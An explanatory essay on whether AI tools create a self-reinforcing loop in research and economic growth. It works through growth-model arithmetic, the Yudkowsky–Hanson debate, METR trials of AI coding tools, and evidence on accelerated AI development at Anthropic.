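The two strong ratings are less impressive than they sound. The researchers estimate each indicator's trend up to 2019, then test whether recent values are unusually high compared with the trend's 2010 level. An indicator that keeps rising as before can therefore get a strong rating, and according to the notes, both indicators are continuing an old upward trend. If capital's share, α, rose from 35% to 40%, the multiplier, 1/(1 − α), would rise from about 1.5 to 1.7, which would strengthen the feedback only slightly.

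One of the supply-chain measures comes closest to testing whether machines are taking over the making of machines. The researchers trace a dollar spent on electronics back through the suppliers to add up how much pays for capital and how much for labour. If all of it paid for capital, machines would be making electronics without human help. Capital's share has stayed flat or fallen slightly. But the measure tracks only who gets paid, so it would miss the improvement if a chip designer on the same salary used a faster computer to finish a better chip sooner.

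## Better tools in research and the long-run rate of innovation

The growth models in the previous section took the yearly improvement in computers as given. To work out how better tools affect that improvement, economists treat research as a kind of production that uses researchers, equipment and existing knowledge to create new technology.

### How much existing knowledge helps

Many models of this kind build on a 1990 paper by the economist Paul Romer. Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the number of researchers. In simplified form, the research equation is:

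*yearly change in A = A^φ × L*

The parameter φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the output of new research. In Romer's model it is 1, so a researcher's yearly contribution grows in proportion to existing technology. If a thousand researchers raise technology by 1% this year, the same thousand can do so every year. Doubling the research staff would permanently double the rate of innovation to 2% a year, which is called a growth effect.

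Over the past century, however, the number of researchers has grown greatly while technology in the leading economies has advanced at a roughly constant rate, as Trammell and Korinek point out. In 1995 Charles Jones published a version of the model with φ below 1. If φ is 0, each researcher adds the same amount every year, no matter how advanced the technology is. If φ is −2, each time technology doubles, the amount a researcher adds falls to a quarter of what it was, and the percentage gain falls to an eighth.

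To keep growth steady while its level of technology doubles, a country needs eight times as many researchers, so its research workforce has to grow three times as fast as its technology. If the workforce grows only as fast as the population, at a rate *n*, technology advances at a third of *n*.

### Putting tools into the equation

Researchers also need equipment, which the next version includes:

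*yearly change in A = A^φ K^β L^λ*

Here *K* is the country's capital stock, and a fixed fraction of it consists of laboratory equipment and research computers. Research output rises by β% if researchers have 1% more equipment, and by λ% if there are 1% more researchers. The rest of the economy makes goods with the same technology:

*Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α)*

Together, the two equations describe a tool loop on a national scale. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output pays for research equipment, and the equipment helps researchers improve technology further.

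The strength of the loop shows up in balanced growth, a long-run path on which output, capital and knowledge each grow at a constant rate. Let *g* be the growth rate of technology. On this path capital grows as fast as output, and the goods equation then implies that both grow at *g + n*. The growth rate of technology is its yearly change divided by *A*, or *A^(φ−1) K^β L^λ*. It stays constant only if the growth of these three factors cancels out:

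*(φ − 1)g + β(g + n) + λn = 0*

Solving for *g* gives:

*g = (β + λ)n / (1 − φ − β)*

If φ is −2, β is 0.3 and λ is 0.7, technology grows at *n*/2.7, or 0.37*n*. If researchers worked without equipment, with β at 0 and λ at 1, it would grow at 0.33*n*, so the feedback raises the rate of innovation by about a tenth. With world population growing by 0.9% a year, technology grows by 0.33% a year with the feedback and 0.30% without it.

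The difference is so small because the gain ratio is low. A 1% improvement in technology eventually gives the country 1% more equipment, which raises research output by 0.3%. But research gets harder as technology advances, so the extra research raises the level of technology by only 0.1% in the long run. The gain ratio is therefore β/(1 − φ), or 0.1, and all the rounds together multiply growth by 1/(1 − 0.1), or 1.11.

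The ratio reaches 1 when φ + β equals 1, and technology can then grow exponentially even with a constant population. Above 1, growth accelerates. The table gives the long-run growth rate for three values of φ.

| | φ = −2 | φ = −0.67 | φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone (β = 0, λ = 1) | 0.33*n* | 0.60*n* | 1.00*n* |
| People with tools (β = 0.3, λ = 0.7) | 0.37*n* | 0.73*n* | 1.43*n* |
| Machines alone (β = 1, λ = 0) | 0.50*n* | 1.50*n* | accelerates |

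In the bottom right corner, φ + β is exactly 1, and growth accelerates because the population is still growing. Everywhere else, the growth rate is proportional to *n*, so if the population stopped growing, technology would keep advancing, but more and more slowly.

### A larger research budget or a growing one

In these models, a bigger research budget raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, which depends on how fast research inputs grow. Suppose φ is −2, the research workforce grows by 3% a year, and technology advances by 1% a year. The government then doubles the number of researchers, and the workforce keeps growing by 3% a year. Technology advances by 2% a year at first, but research gets harder as technology moves ahead of its old path. The rate falls to 1.6% after ten years, 1.3% after twenty-three and 1.1% after forty-six, and continues back towards 1%. In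 the end, technology is 26% more advanced than it would have been.

A single improvement in research tools has the same effect. If a new microscope made every researcher twice as productive, the figures would be the same.

A tool that keeps getting better, by contrast, raises the growth rate of technology for as long as it improves at the same pace. Suppose research output rises by 0.1% for every 1% improvement in computers, and the quality of computers per dollar rises by 20% a year because of work done in another industry. In the model with β at 0.3, this adds 2 percentage points a year to the growth of research inputs, and 2/2.7, or about 0.74 points, to the growth of technology. That is twice what a population growing by 1% a year would add. But the other industry has to keep up its pace, and the chip makers did so by hiring ever more researchers.

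### Research productivity across the economy

The study that found an 18-fold rise in the research effort needed to double chip density also covered the rest of the economy. Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes its finding that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years. To keep growth constant, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years, which means 16 times as much after 52 years.

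National totals alone can't establish that ideas are getting harder to find, because research productivity can fall in the total without falling for any single product. In several models from the late 1990s, this happens because a growing economy makes more kinds of products and spreads its researchers among them, so each product gets the same amount of research as before and improves at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues therefore examined research on particular products. Besides chips, they looked at crop yields, medical research and individual listed companies, and found research productivity falling there too. In most of these cases, growth stayed fairly stable because research effort rose.

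Trammell and Korinek report that these estimates put the ratio λ/(1 − φ) at about a third when people do all the research. If λ is 1, this gives the φ of −2 used above. The data can't separate the two parameters, and a λ of 0.5 with a φ of −0.5 fits equally well. The long-run result doesn't depend on the choice. With the second pair, if equipment still accounts for 30% of the combined effect, β is 0.15, λ falls to 0.35, and growth is again 0.37*n*.

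Researchers had tools throughout the period, so the measured third may already include the feedback. In that case, φ would be about −2.3 and growth without the feedback would be 0.30*n*. Tools would still add about a tenth to that rate.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* repeats the objection that constant effort needn't produce constant percentage growth. This objection matters less for the national figures than for chips, because if research effort grows three times as fast as technology, the absolute amount each researcher adds is also falling.

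According to Trammell and Korinek, a 2024 paper by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argues that researchers' average ability fell as a larger share of the population went into research. Correcting for this raises the ratio from a third to three-fifths, the figure in the middle column of the table. The correction matters for AI because a developer can copy its best system any number of times without lowering average ability.

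Yudkowsky suspected something similar in 2013. He noted that the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He thought social factors might be reducing the average researcher's contribution about as fast as the number of researchers grew.

As with chips, better computers may hide part of the difficulty. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, so $100,000 spent on computers counts the same whether it buys old machines or much faster new ones.

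### Tasks that machines can't do

With β at 0.3, the equation with tools implies that a thousand times as much equipment always gives about eight times as much research, even if the number of researchers never changes. This property is convenient but doubtful, because the staff of a real laboratory would run out of time to use the extra equipment.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed a model that can handle this problem by dividing work into tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do only a fraction *b*. The tasks are poor substitutes, so plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Trammell and Korinek use the model for the production of goods, but the arithmetic works equally well for research. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is a half, and machines are plentiful enough to do every task they can, the result is:

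*research output = 1 / (b²/M + (1 − b)²/L)*

*M* is the number of machines, each as productive as a person at the tasks it can do, and *L* is the number of people. The table shows research output as a multiple of what the people would produce without machines. Where machines are scarce, people also do some of the tasks that machines can do, and output is proportional to the total number of people and machines.

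| Tasks machines can do | As many machines as people | 10 times as many | 100 times as many | Unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 55 | 100 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 101 | no limit |

If machines can do half the tasks, unlimited machines raise output only fourfold. Under Amdahl's law, output would only double, because extra machine work can't make up for any of the shortage of human work. The table also shows that a bottleneck matters only once machines are plentiful. With a hundred machines per person, a laboratory would gain nothing by automating the last 1% of its tasks.

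In the model, automation can also continue for centuries without making growth explode. Suppose that machines are plentiful and take over 5% of the remaining human tasks every year. People then concentrate on fewer tasks, and output grows by about 10% a year. Growth stays at this rate as long as machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year and remain plentiful.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have applied this reasoning to AI in a paper on how "weak links" tame a growth explosion. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that, in their model, AI raises output by only 4% by 2040, and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Ideas raise output, and some of that output pays for research that produces more ideas. This feedback is slow because tasks that still depend on people limit output, and with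 it the money for research.

In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, Benjamin Jones describes an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018 with a single combine harvester. Farming has improved so much that its share of American output has fallen from about half to a couple of per cent, and further improvements hardly affect the total. Jones sees the same pattern in computing, which became more than 30% cheaper each year for decades while economic growth seemed, if anything, to slow down. Computers were already excellent research tools in those decades, so he doubts that better ones will change the growth rate.

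Research has its own bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones points out that any set of facts fits an infinite number of theories, so scientists need new facts to choose between them. An AI that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait years for one. In his review of the 2021 report, Jones also thought that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive functions. This is much less true of today's systems, but they would still have to wait for experimental equipment to be built.

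### Research aimed at the bottleneck

Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti treat ideas as a single stock that improves every task. In practice, firms would have strong incentives to aim their research at the tasks that slow down all the others.

The task model shows how strong these incentives can be. If machines can do 90% of the tasks and outnumber people a thousand to one, doubling the number of machines raises output by 4%, while a tool that makes people twice as productive at the remaining tasks raises it by 86%. Trammell and Korinek make a related point about the economy's past. Because capital accumulates and labour doesn't, labour is the scarcer input, and technology that makes it more productive tends to be more profitable to develop.

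But these incentives aren't new. Hospitals, schools and builders would have paid well for the kind of progress that farmers and chip makers enjoyed, and productivity in much of the service sector still grew slowly. Directing research at a bottleneck works only if somebody can find an improvement there. In Benjamin Jones's example, self-driving cars replace the driver, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town sooner and may make the traffic worse. Faster trips would require inventing a new way of travelling, which is another research problem.

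Tom Davidson, who wrote the Coefficient Giving report that Benjamin Jones was reviewing, replied that the economy could grow enormously before such limits mattered. World output per person was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year. If AI gave everyone that much within 18 years, output would grow by about 30% a year, mostly without new kinds of goods. AI could also supply medical advice, teaching and legal work in any quantity, and tell less skilled workers what to do. Davidson accepted that these services would eventually become so cheap that they hardly counted in total output, as corn had, but he expected very large gains first.

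His argument is stronger for expert advice than for the other things a millionaire consumes, such as large houses and the attention of staff. An economy would need huge numbers of robots to supply those to everyone. His argument is also about how far output can rise, not whether the rate of innovation keeps rising.

Coey also suggests that better machines may help people do the bottleneck tasks faster, even if people still have to do them. Jones and Tonetti treat capital and labour as perfect substitutes within each task, so a machine either replaces the worker or doesn't help. That leaves out cases such as a researcher checking an experiment with an AI's help. Coey acknowledges that "it takes a model to beat a model" and hasn't built one with any of these changes.

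### Automating research or automating production

If machines could do all the research while people were still needed to make goods, the feedback would be stronger but not necessarily explosive. Trammell and Korinek calculate that long-run growth would rise from a third to a half of the rate of population growth, as in the first column of the earlier table. The gain ratio would be a third. Population growth would still determine the long-run growth rate, because technology raises output only by making people more productive, and the number of research machines depends on output.

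The move to that new rate could still be dramatic. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. With φ at −2, research effort that kept doubling every ten months would eventually make technology double every thirty months. Growth in effort must eventually slow, because building the chips would still require people. But spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of American output, so rapid growth could continue for a long time first.

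Automated research could also have a higher gain ratio than human research. Human brains can't grow, and they communicate with each other slowly. Machines could work as one large system instead of many separate researchers, so they might waste less of any extra effort through duplication and poor communication. Trammell and Korinek also cite a model in which ideas get harder to find partly because people can't consider large combinations of existing ideas at once. A growing AI system might have less of this difficulty, which would mean a higher φ. Some fields also have much better returns than the economy as a whole. Estimates for chips and for AI software are above the threshold of 1, at least if progress there doesn't depend on other industries.

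There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. If experiments must be done in sequence, adding researchers stops helping beyond some number, and the rate of innovation has a limit. Machines may also need information that only comes from people using products, in which case the growth of the whole economy would limit research. And a company invests in a better process because it expects to profit until somebody invents an even better one. If inventions came much faster, that period would be shorter and the company would have less reason to invest. In an extreme version of this argument by Aghion, Jones and Jones, partly automating research slows growth.

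Automating production has a more certain effect. As the previous section described, machines that can do all the work of making goods and more machines produce rapid growth even if technology stands still. They also strengthen the research loop, because an improvement in technology leads to a much larger increase in capital. Trammell and Korinek give a condition for acceleration when technology raises the productivity of all inputs equally. In the notation used here, it is:

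*β / (1 − α) > 1 − φ*

If β is again 0.3 and φ is −2, the right side is 3. When capital's share of income, α, is a third, the left side is only 0.45, so the loop is far too weak to make growth accelerate. If machines took over production and left only 5% of income to land and natural resources, α would be 0.95 and the left side would be 6. Growth would then accelerate because laboratories would have vastly more tools, even though the tools would be no better at research than before and people would still do most of the research.

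Automating research and automating production are hard to separate in practice. Machines that can do research could work on replacing people in factories, so a boom in research might bring automated production sooner and thereby become permanent.

### Whether the growth models apply to AI

Hanson thought growth theory was the right place to start when thinking about AI. In his view, anyone can invent a new abstraction, so people should test abstractions on familiar cases before using them on unfamiliar ones. Hundreds of economists had spent decades comparing growth models with each other and with data.

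On 4 December 2008 Yudkowsky replied with a post called "Underconstrained Abstractions". Commenters had directed him to the growth literature, where he found an influential model in which people create ideas by combining existing ones. If they combine them in threes, 10 ideas give 120 combinations, 100 give 161,700 and 1,000 give about 166 million. There are soon far more combinations than people can explore, so the number of explorers limits progress. Yudkowsky pointed out that the model's predictions depend only on this limit. Any other model with more ideas than explorers would fit the data equally well, so a good fit is no evidence that ideas come from combinations. He added that his friends in venture capital would laugh at the idea that the supply of really good ideas is unlimited.

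His objection also applies to the estimates of φ. Two pairs of values for λ and φ can fit the past equally well and imply the same effect from adding researchers, but imply different effects from making researchers think faster. Suppose λ is 1 and φ is −2. A hundred times as many researchers would eventually make technology 4.6 times as advanced, and so would the same researchers thinking a hundred times as fast. If λ is 0.5 and φ is −0.5, the extra researchers would still make technology 4.6 times as advanced, but the faster ones would make it 22 times as advanced, because thinking faster doesn't duplicate work the way adding researchers does.

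Yudkowsky made the qualitative version of this argument in the comments. Someone with chips a hundred times as fast could run a hundred times as many researchers or run the same ones a hundred times as fast, and would choose whichever mixture worked best. The effect must therefore be at least as large as that of speeding up the researchers a hundredfold. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently from the speed of other workers.

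Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what counts as a tested model. Yudkowsky asked how chips would have progressed if computers had been able to run human-level researchers in 1970. Hanson pointed to his paper on machine intelligence, which used one of the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky answered that the paper made workers cheaper but left out minds faster than human ones, and asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add before his model became untested too. The question was fair, because Hanson's equations were standard but no economist had ever tested them on an economy whose workers were machines.

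In his 2013 paper on the returns to cognitive reinvestment, Yudkowsky put the dispute in terms of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that an observed relation, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, can break down when a government changes its policy to exploit it, so forecasters need to understand its causes. Yudkowsky thought growth curves could break down in the same way, because human brains had stayed essentially the same throughout the history of technology. Coey raises this objection to Jones and Tonetti, who fit their model to more than forty years of data. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ. Coey admits that the evidence so far is mostly anecdotal.

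The 2013 paper describes three possible outcomes. In the first, an AI that invests an amount of thought *w* in improving itself gains only log(*w*). If it starts with 1,000 units, it gains about 6.9, and reinvesting the resulting 1,006.9 gains it about 6.9 again, so reinvestment hardly matters. In the second, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, which is roughly Hanson's view as Yudkowsky understood it. In the third, one AI improves itself so fast that no one else can keep up. Yudkowsky favoured the third but didn't think a single historical curve could settle which was right. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of rating points, while human evolution didn't need ever longer periods to produce each advance in intelligence. He wanted causal models that fit all such cases at once.

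Yudkowsky expected better-designed minds to matter most, larger or faster minds less, and a greater number of minds least. He complained that Hanson's model included only the number. Hanson, responding to a draft, said he didn't think the other factors were negligible, but that every model has to neglect something important. Yudkowsky accepted this in general but thought that these omissions all made the forecast too slow. He may be right about the direction, but he conceded that he didn't have enough data for a quantitative forecast, so he couldn't say how much too slow it was.

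Their remaining disagreement was largely about how much the architecture of AI systems matters. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, someone who appears to be Hanson wrote that the 2013 paper had clarified Yudkowsky's view, but that he hadn't seen architecture matter as much as Yudkowsky believed. Muehlhauser quotes a later passage in which Hanson says that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to performance in 60 years of AI research. Another commenter thought economics could easily model a sudden takeoff, and hoped both sides would accept a model with adjustable parameters and then argue about the parameter values.

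## AI tools in software and AI research

Yudkowsky's imaginary researchers did all their work on the chips they designed. Programmers and scientists at AI companies still do some of the work themselves, so a gain in writing code improves the next model only if the code becomes working software, the software speeds up research, and the research produces better AI. Independent researchers have run trials of AI coding tools, but most of the figures on AI's effect on research come from the AI companies.

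### Trials with programmers

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a randomised trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

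METR ran a second trial with tools from late 2025. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (METR, 2026). Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that run from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new recruits.

Developers kept some work out of the trial because they expected AI to speed it up, so both estimates are probably too low. METR (2026) explains in a progress report that many developers also ran several AI agents at once, so timing a single task no longer measures how much they get done.

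Counting the changes developers finish would avoid the timing problem, but it is a cruder measure because a developer with an agent may submit several small changes instead of one large one. A colleague usually still has to check each change.

### From more code to more software

Faster coding doesn't bring an equal rise in finished software, because teams must also decide what to build, then test, review and release the code.

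Suppose coding is 40% of a software team's work and AI makes it three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the team then releases only about 36% more software, because the other 60% of the work takes as long as before.

The extra code may also be worth less. When a feature takes an afternoon instead of a week, programmers build features they would once have skipped. In a survey of technical workers in early 2026 (METR, 2026), the median worker reported working three times as fast, but producing work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Even that may be too high, because respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time when developers in METR's first trial were taking 19% longer with it. The two groups were different, but the developers in the trial also badly misjudged their own speed.

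When AI companies write code for their own research, they can skip some of the steps involved in releasing software. A script that one researcher writes to run an experiment doesn't need documentation, customers or an app store listing. More of the productivity gain from faster coding could therefore carry over to research than to commercial software.

### What the companies report

*When AI builds itself*, from Claude developer Anthropic, describes how the company's staff went from copying snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. The table collects self-reported figures cited by the education company DeepLearning.AI in *RSI Is the New AGI*, by InfoCom in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), and by Cunningham and colleagues.

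| Measure | Company | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | Anthropic | under 5%, before its coding agent | 80%, mid-2026 |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | 1, as an index for 2024 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Research decisions in which Claude did better than people | Anthropic | 50%, models of 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude led | Anthropic | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
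| Share of research computing spent on running coding agents | OpenAI | 1, as an index | 100, six months later, in July 2026 |

None of these is a measure of research progress. An eightfold rise in lines of code may produce much less than eight times as much useful software. OpenAI's hundredfold rise in spending shows that the company values the agents, but it doesn't show how much they discover. The comparison of research decisions comes closer, because it tests the ability to choose well what to try next, which Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgment.

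In the work that Claude led, people gave only general direction. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work fell into this category. In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam pointed out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the same chart shows Claude leading or collaborating on more than 90% of the tasks but completing none autonomously.

OpenAI said in September that its systems, directed by people, regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. The company's data show much weaker results when its models worked without help. According to Naam, the models succeeded alone on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and on 80% of those that would take about 15 minutes. These July figures were close to the average for the first seven months of the year. On METR's benchmark of well-defined programming tasks, a leading Anthropic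 model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person three hours. The models and tasks differ, but real research seems to be a good deal harder for AI than the benchmarks suggest.

METR independently compared the cost of human and AI research on one narrow problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. Each 1% of extra speed took people roughly 16 hours of work, and METR valued that work at about $2,500. METR then gave six AI models a version that people had already heavily optimised and let them spend up to $10,000, which would pay for about a 4% speedup from human contributors. The models made only small contributions.

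Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low ones. The harvest jumps when the robot first enters an orchard. Once the low branches are bare, more hours of picking add little, and the next jump requires a taller robot. A burst of discoveries after the release of a new agent is therefore weak evidence of a lasting rise in the rate of discovery.

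### Anthropic's doubled pace

Until November 2026, outsiders had little way of checking whether this help made better models arrive sooner. METR then published the results of 11 weeks of work at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers examined test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

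| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, didn't cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

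Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and noted that METR didn't think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

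The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. There are good reasons to discount such numbers. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, criticised its sample size and the framing of its questions, and warned that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

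But both figures can be right. If AI made part of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, a total speed-up of 1.7 times would mean that part made up about 45% of the process. Doing it instantly would raise the total speed-up only to 1.8 times. On these numbers, Anthropic would gain little from making Claude faster at what it already does, and further acceleration would have to come from tasks Claude can't yet do.

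Much of the evidence depends on unreleased models, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from released models alone, one could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump. Hanson's secretive UberTool would have left the same gap in the evidence. The combined figure of 1.4 times for several companies also suggests that rivals either haven't sped up as much or haven't shown their best models.

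### Whether Anthropic crossed its own line

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its public report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research a great deal, but by less than twofold. It was less certain in the confidential version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

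On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

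A doubled pace does not prove that the loop sustains itself. If Anthropic's index keeps rising along a line twice as steep as before, the company has switched once to a faster rate, and the pace has not kept increasing with each new model. The speed may also come from putting in more work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which an AI system passes only if the next system it helps to build needs less effort to achieve another gain of similar size. Progress can speed up while each improvement takes more work, as long as the total amount of work grows even faster. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that finds this pattern in AI, where progress has accelerated while each unit of it has become more expensive.

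New methods can also change the pace of progress without any feedback from better tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability by April 2026, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented this technique, and it raised scores at every company that adopted it.

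### A software loop on fixed hardware

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work out when the feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself. They imagine AI that can do all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of chips. "Software" here means everything about an AI system except its hardware, including its structure, training methods and data. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

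The result depends on how much progress the extra researchers make:

*return to research = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of research effort*

If the return is above 1, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the software's efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If extra researchers never duplicate each other's work, a return of 2 means each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. At a return of 0.8, each takes 19% longer than the one before, so progress continues but slows. Checking whether the return is above 1 is the same test as checking whether the gain ratio is above 1, applied to software alone.

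Eth and Davidson estimated the return by comparing the rate of past software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. The computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling of efficiency every 6 months and concluded that this probably outpaced the growth in research effort.

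Cunningham and colleagues cite staff numbers that allow a rough estimate of the return. Leading AI companies doubled or tripled their staff each year, which puts the return between 1.3 and 2. But researchers also had far more computing power each year, and some of the improvement in software came from the experiments they ran with it.

The record of other kinds of software is a further reason for caution. The efficiency of image recognition doubled only every 15 or 16 months, while that of programs that play the board game Go doubled every 4 months. In a survey of many types of algorithm, almost half the types had hardly improved in decades. A high return now doesn't rule out a limit, and nobody knows how close language models are to theirs.

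### Whether experiments hold back the loop

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips could propose far more experiments than they could run.

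How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that researchers, human or AI, account for a third of the inputs to research and experiments for the rest, and that a 1% increase in either raises total effort in proportion to its share. If the number of experiments stayed fixed, a thousand times as many researchers would raise total effort only tenfold. The return of 1.3 to 2 would fall to between 0.4 and 0.7, and the loop would slow down instead of accelerating.

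Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency let researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the number of experiments would keep up with the researchers, and the full return would apply. They also answer the objection that training a new model takes months, arguing that more efficient software shortens training too.

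Their answer depends on small experiments being as informative as large ones. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that software efficiency had improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Many of the best ideas seem to help only at large scale, where experiments are expensive. In the extreme case, better software is worth nothing until there are enough chips to use it. But the study covers a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so researchers had good reason to look for ideas that suited large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for different ideas.

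Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use data to determine how easily AI companies can substitute staff and computing for each other. If substitution is easy, companies should use more of whichever becomes cheaper. Their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly give some of its teams more people and others more computing. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

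METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against the experimental limit. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and it was adding chips throughout, so its experience can't show what would happen if its computing power stopped growing.

### How strong the loop is now

Full automation isn't necessary for feedback. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues model a company in which people and AI do the research together. The calculation behind their 9% estimate and 15% threshold goes once around the loop:

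1. A new model scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It raises research effort by some percentage, which the economists put at 9%.
2. The extra effort improves software efficiency. Efficiency tripled each year while staff and experimental computing also roughly tripled, so the return to research is 1, and efficiency eventually ends up 9% higher too.
3. Better efficiency raises the capability of the next model. Judging by the effect of more training compute, a doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points, so a 9% rise is worth 0.56.

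A gain of one point therefore leads to a further 0.56 points, a gain ratio well below 1. The 9% comes from spreading a fourfold rise in productivity, reported by Anthropic's engineers, over the 16 index points between a February 2025 model and a 2026 model.

Each step uses a number that could easily be wrong. Estimates of yearly progress in software efficiency vary widely, partly because some cover only the initial training on text and others include later refinements. If everything else stays the same, these estimates give the following ratios.

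| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| 3 times (used in the calculation) | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.2 |

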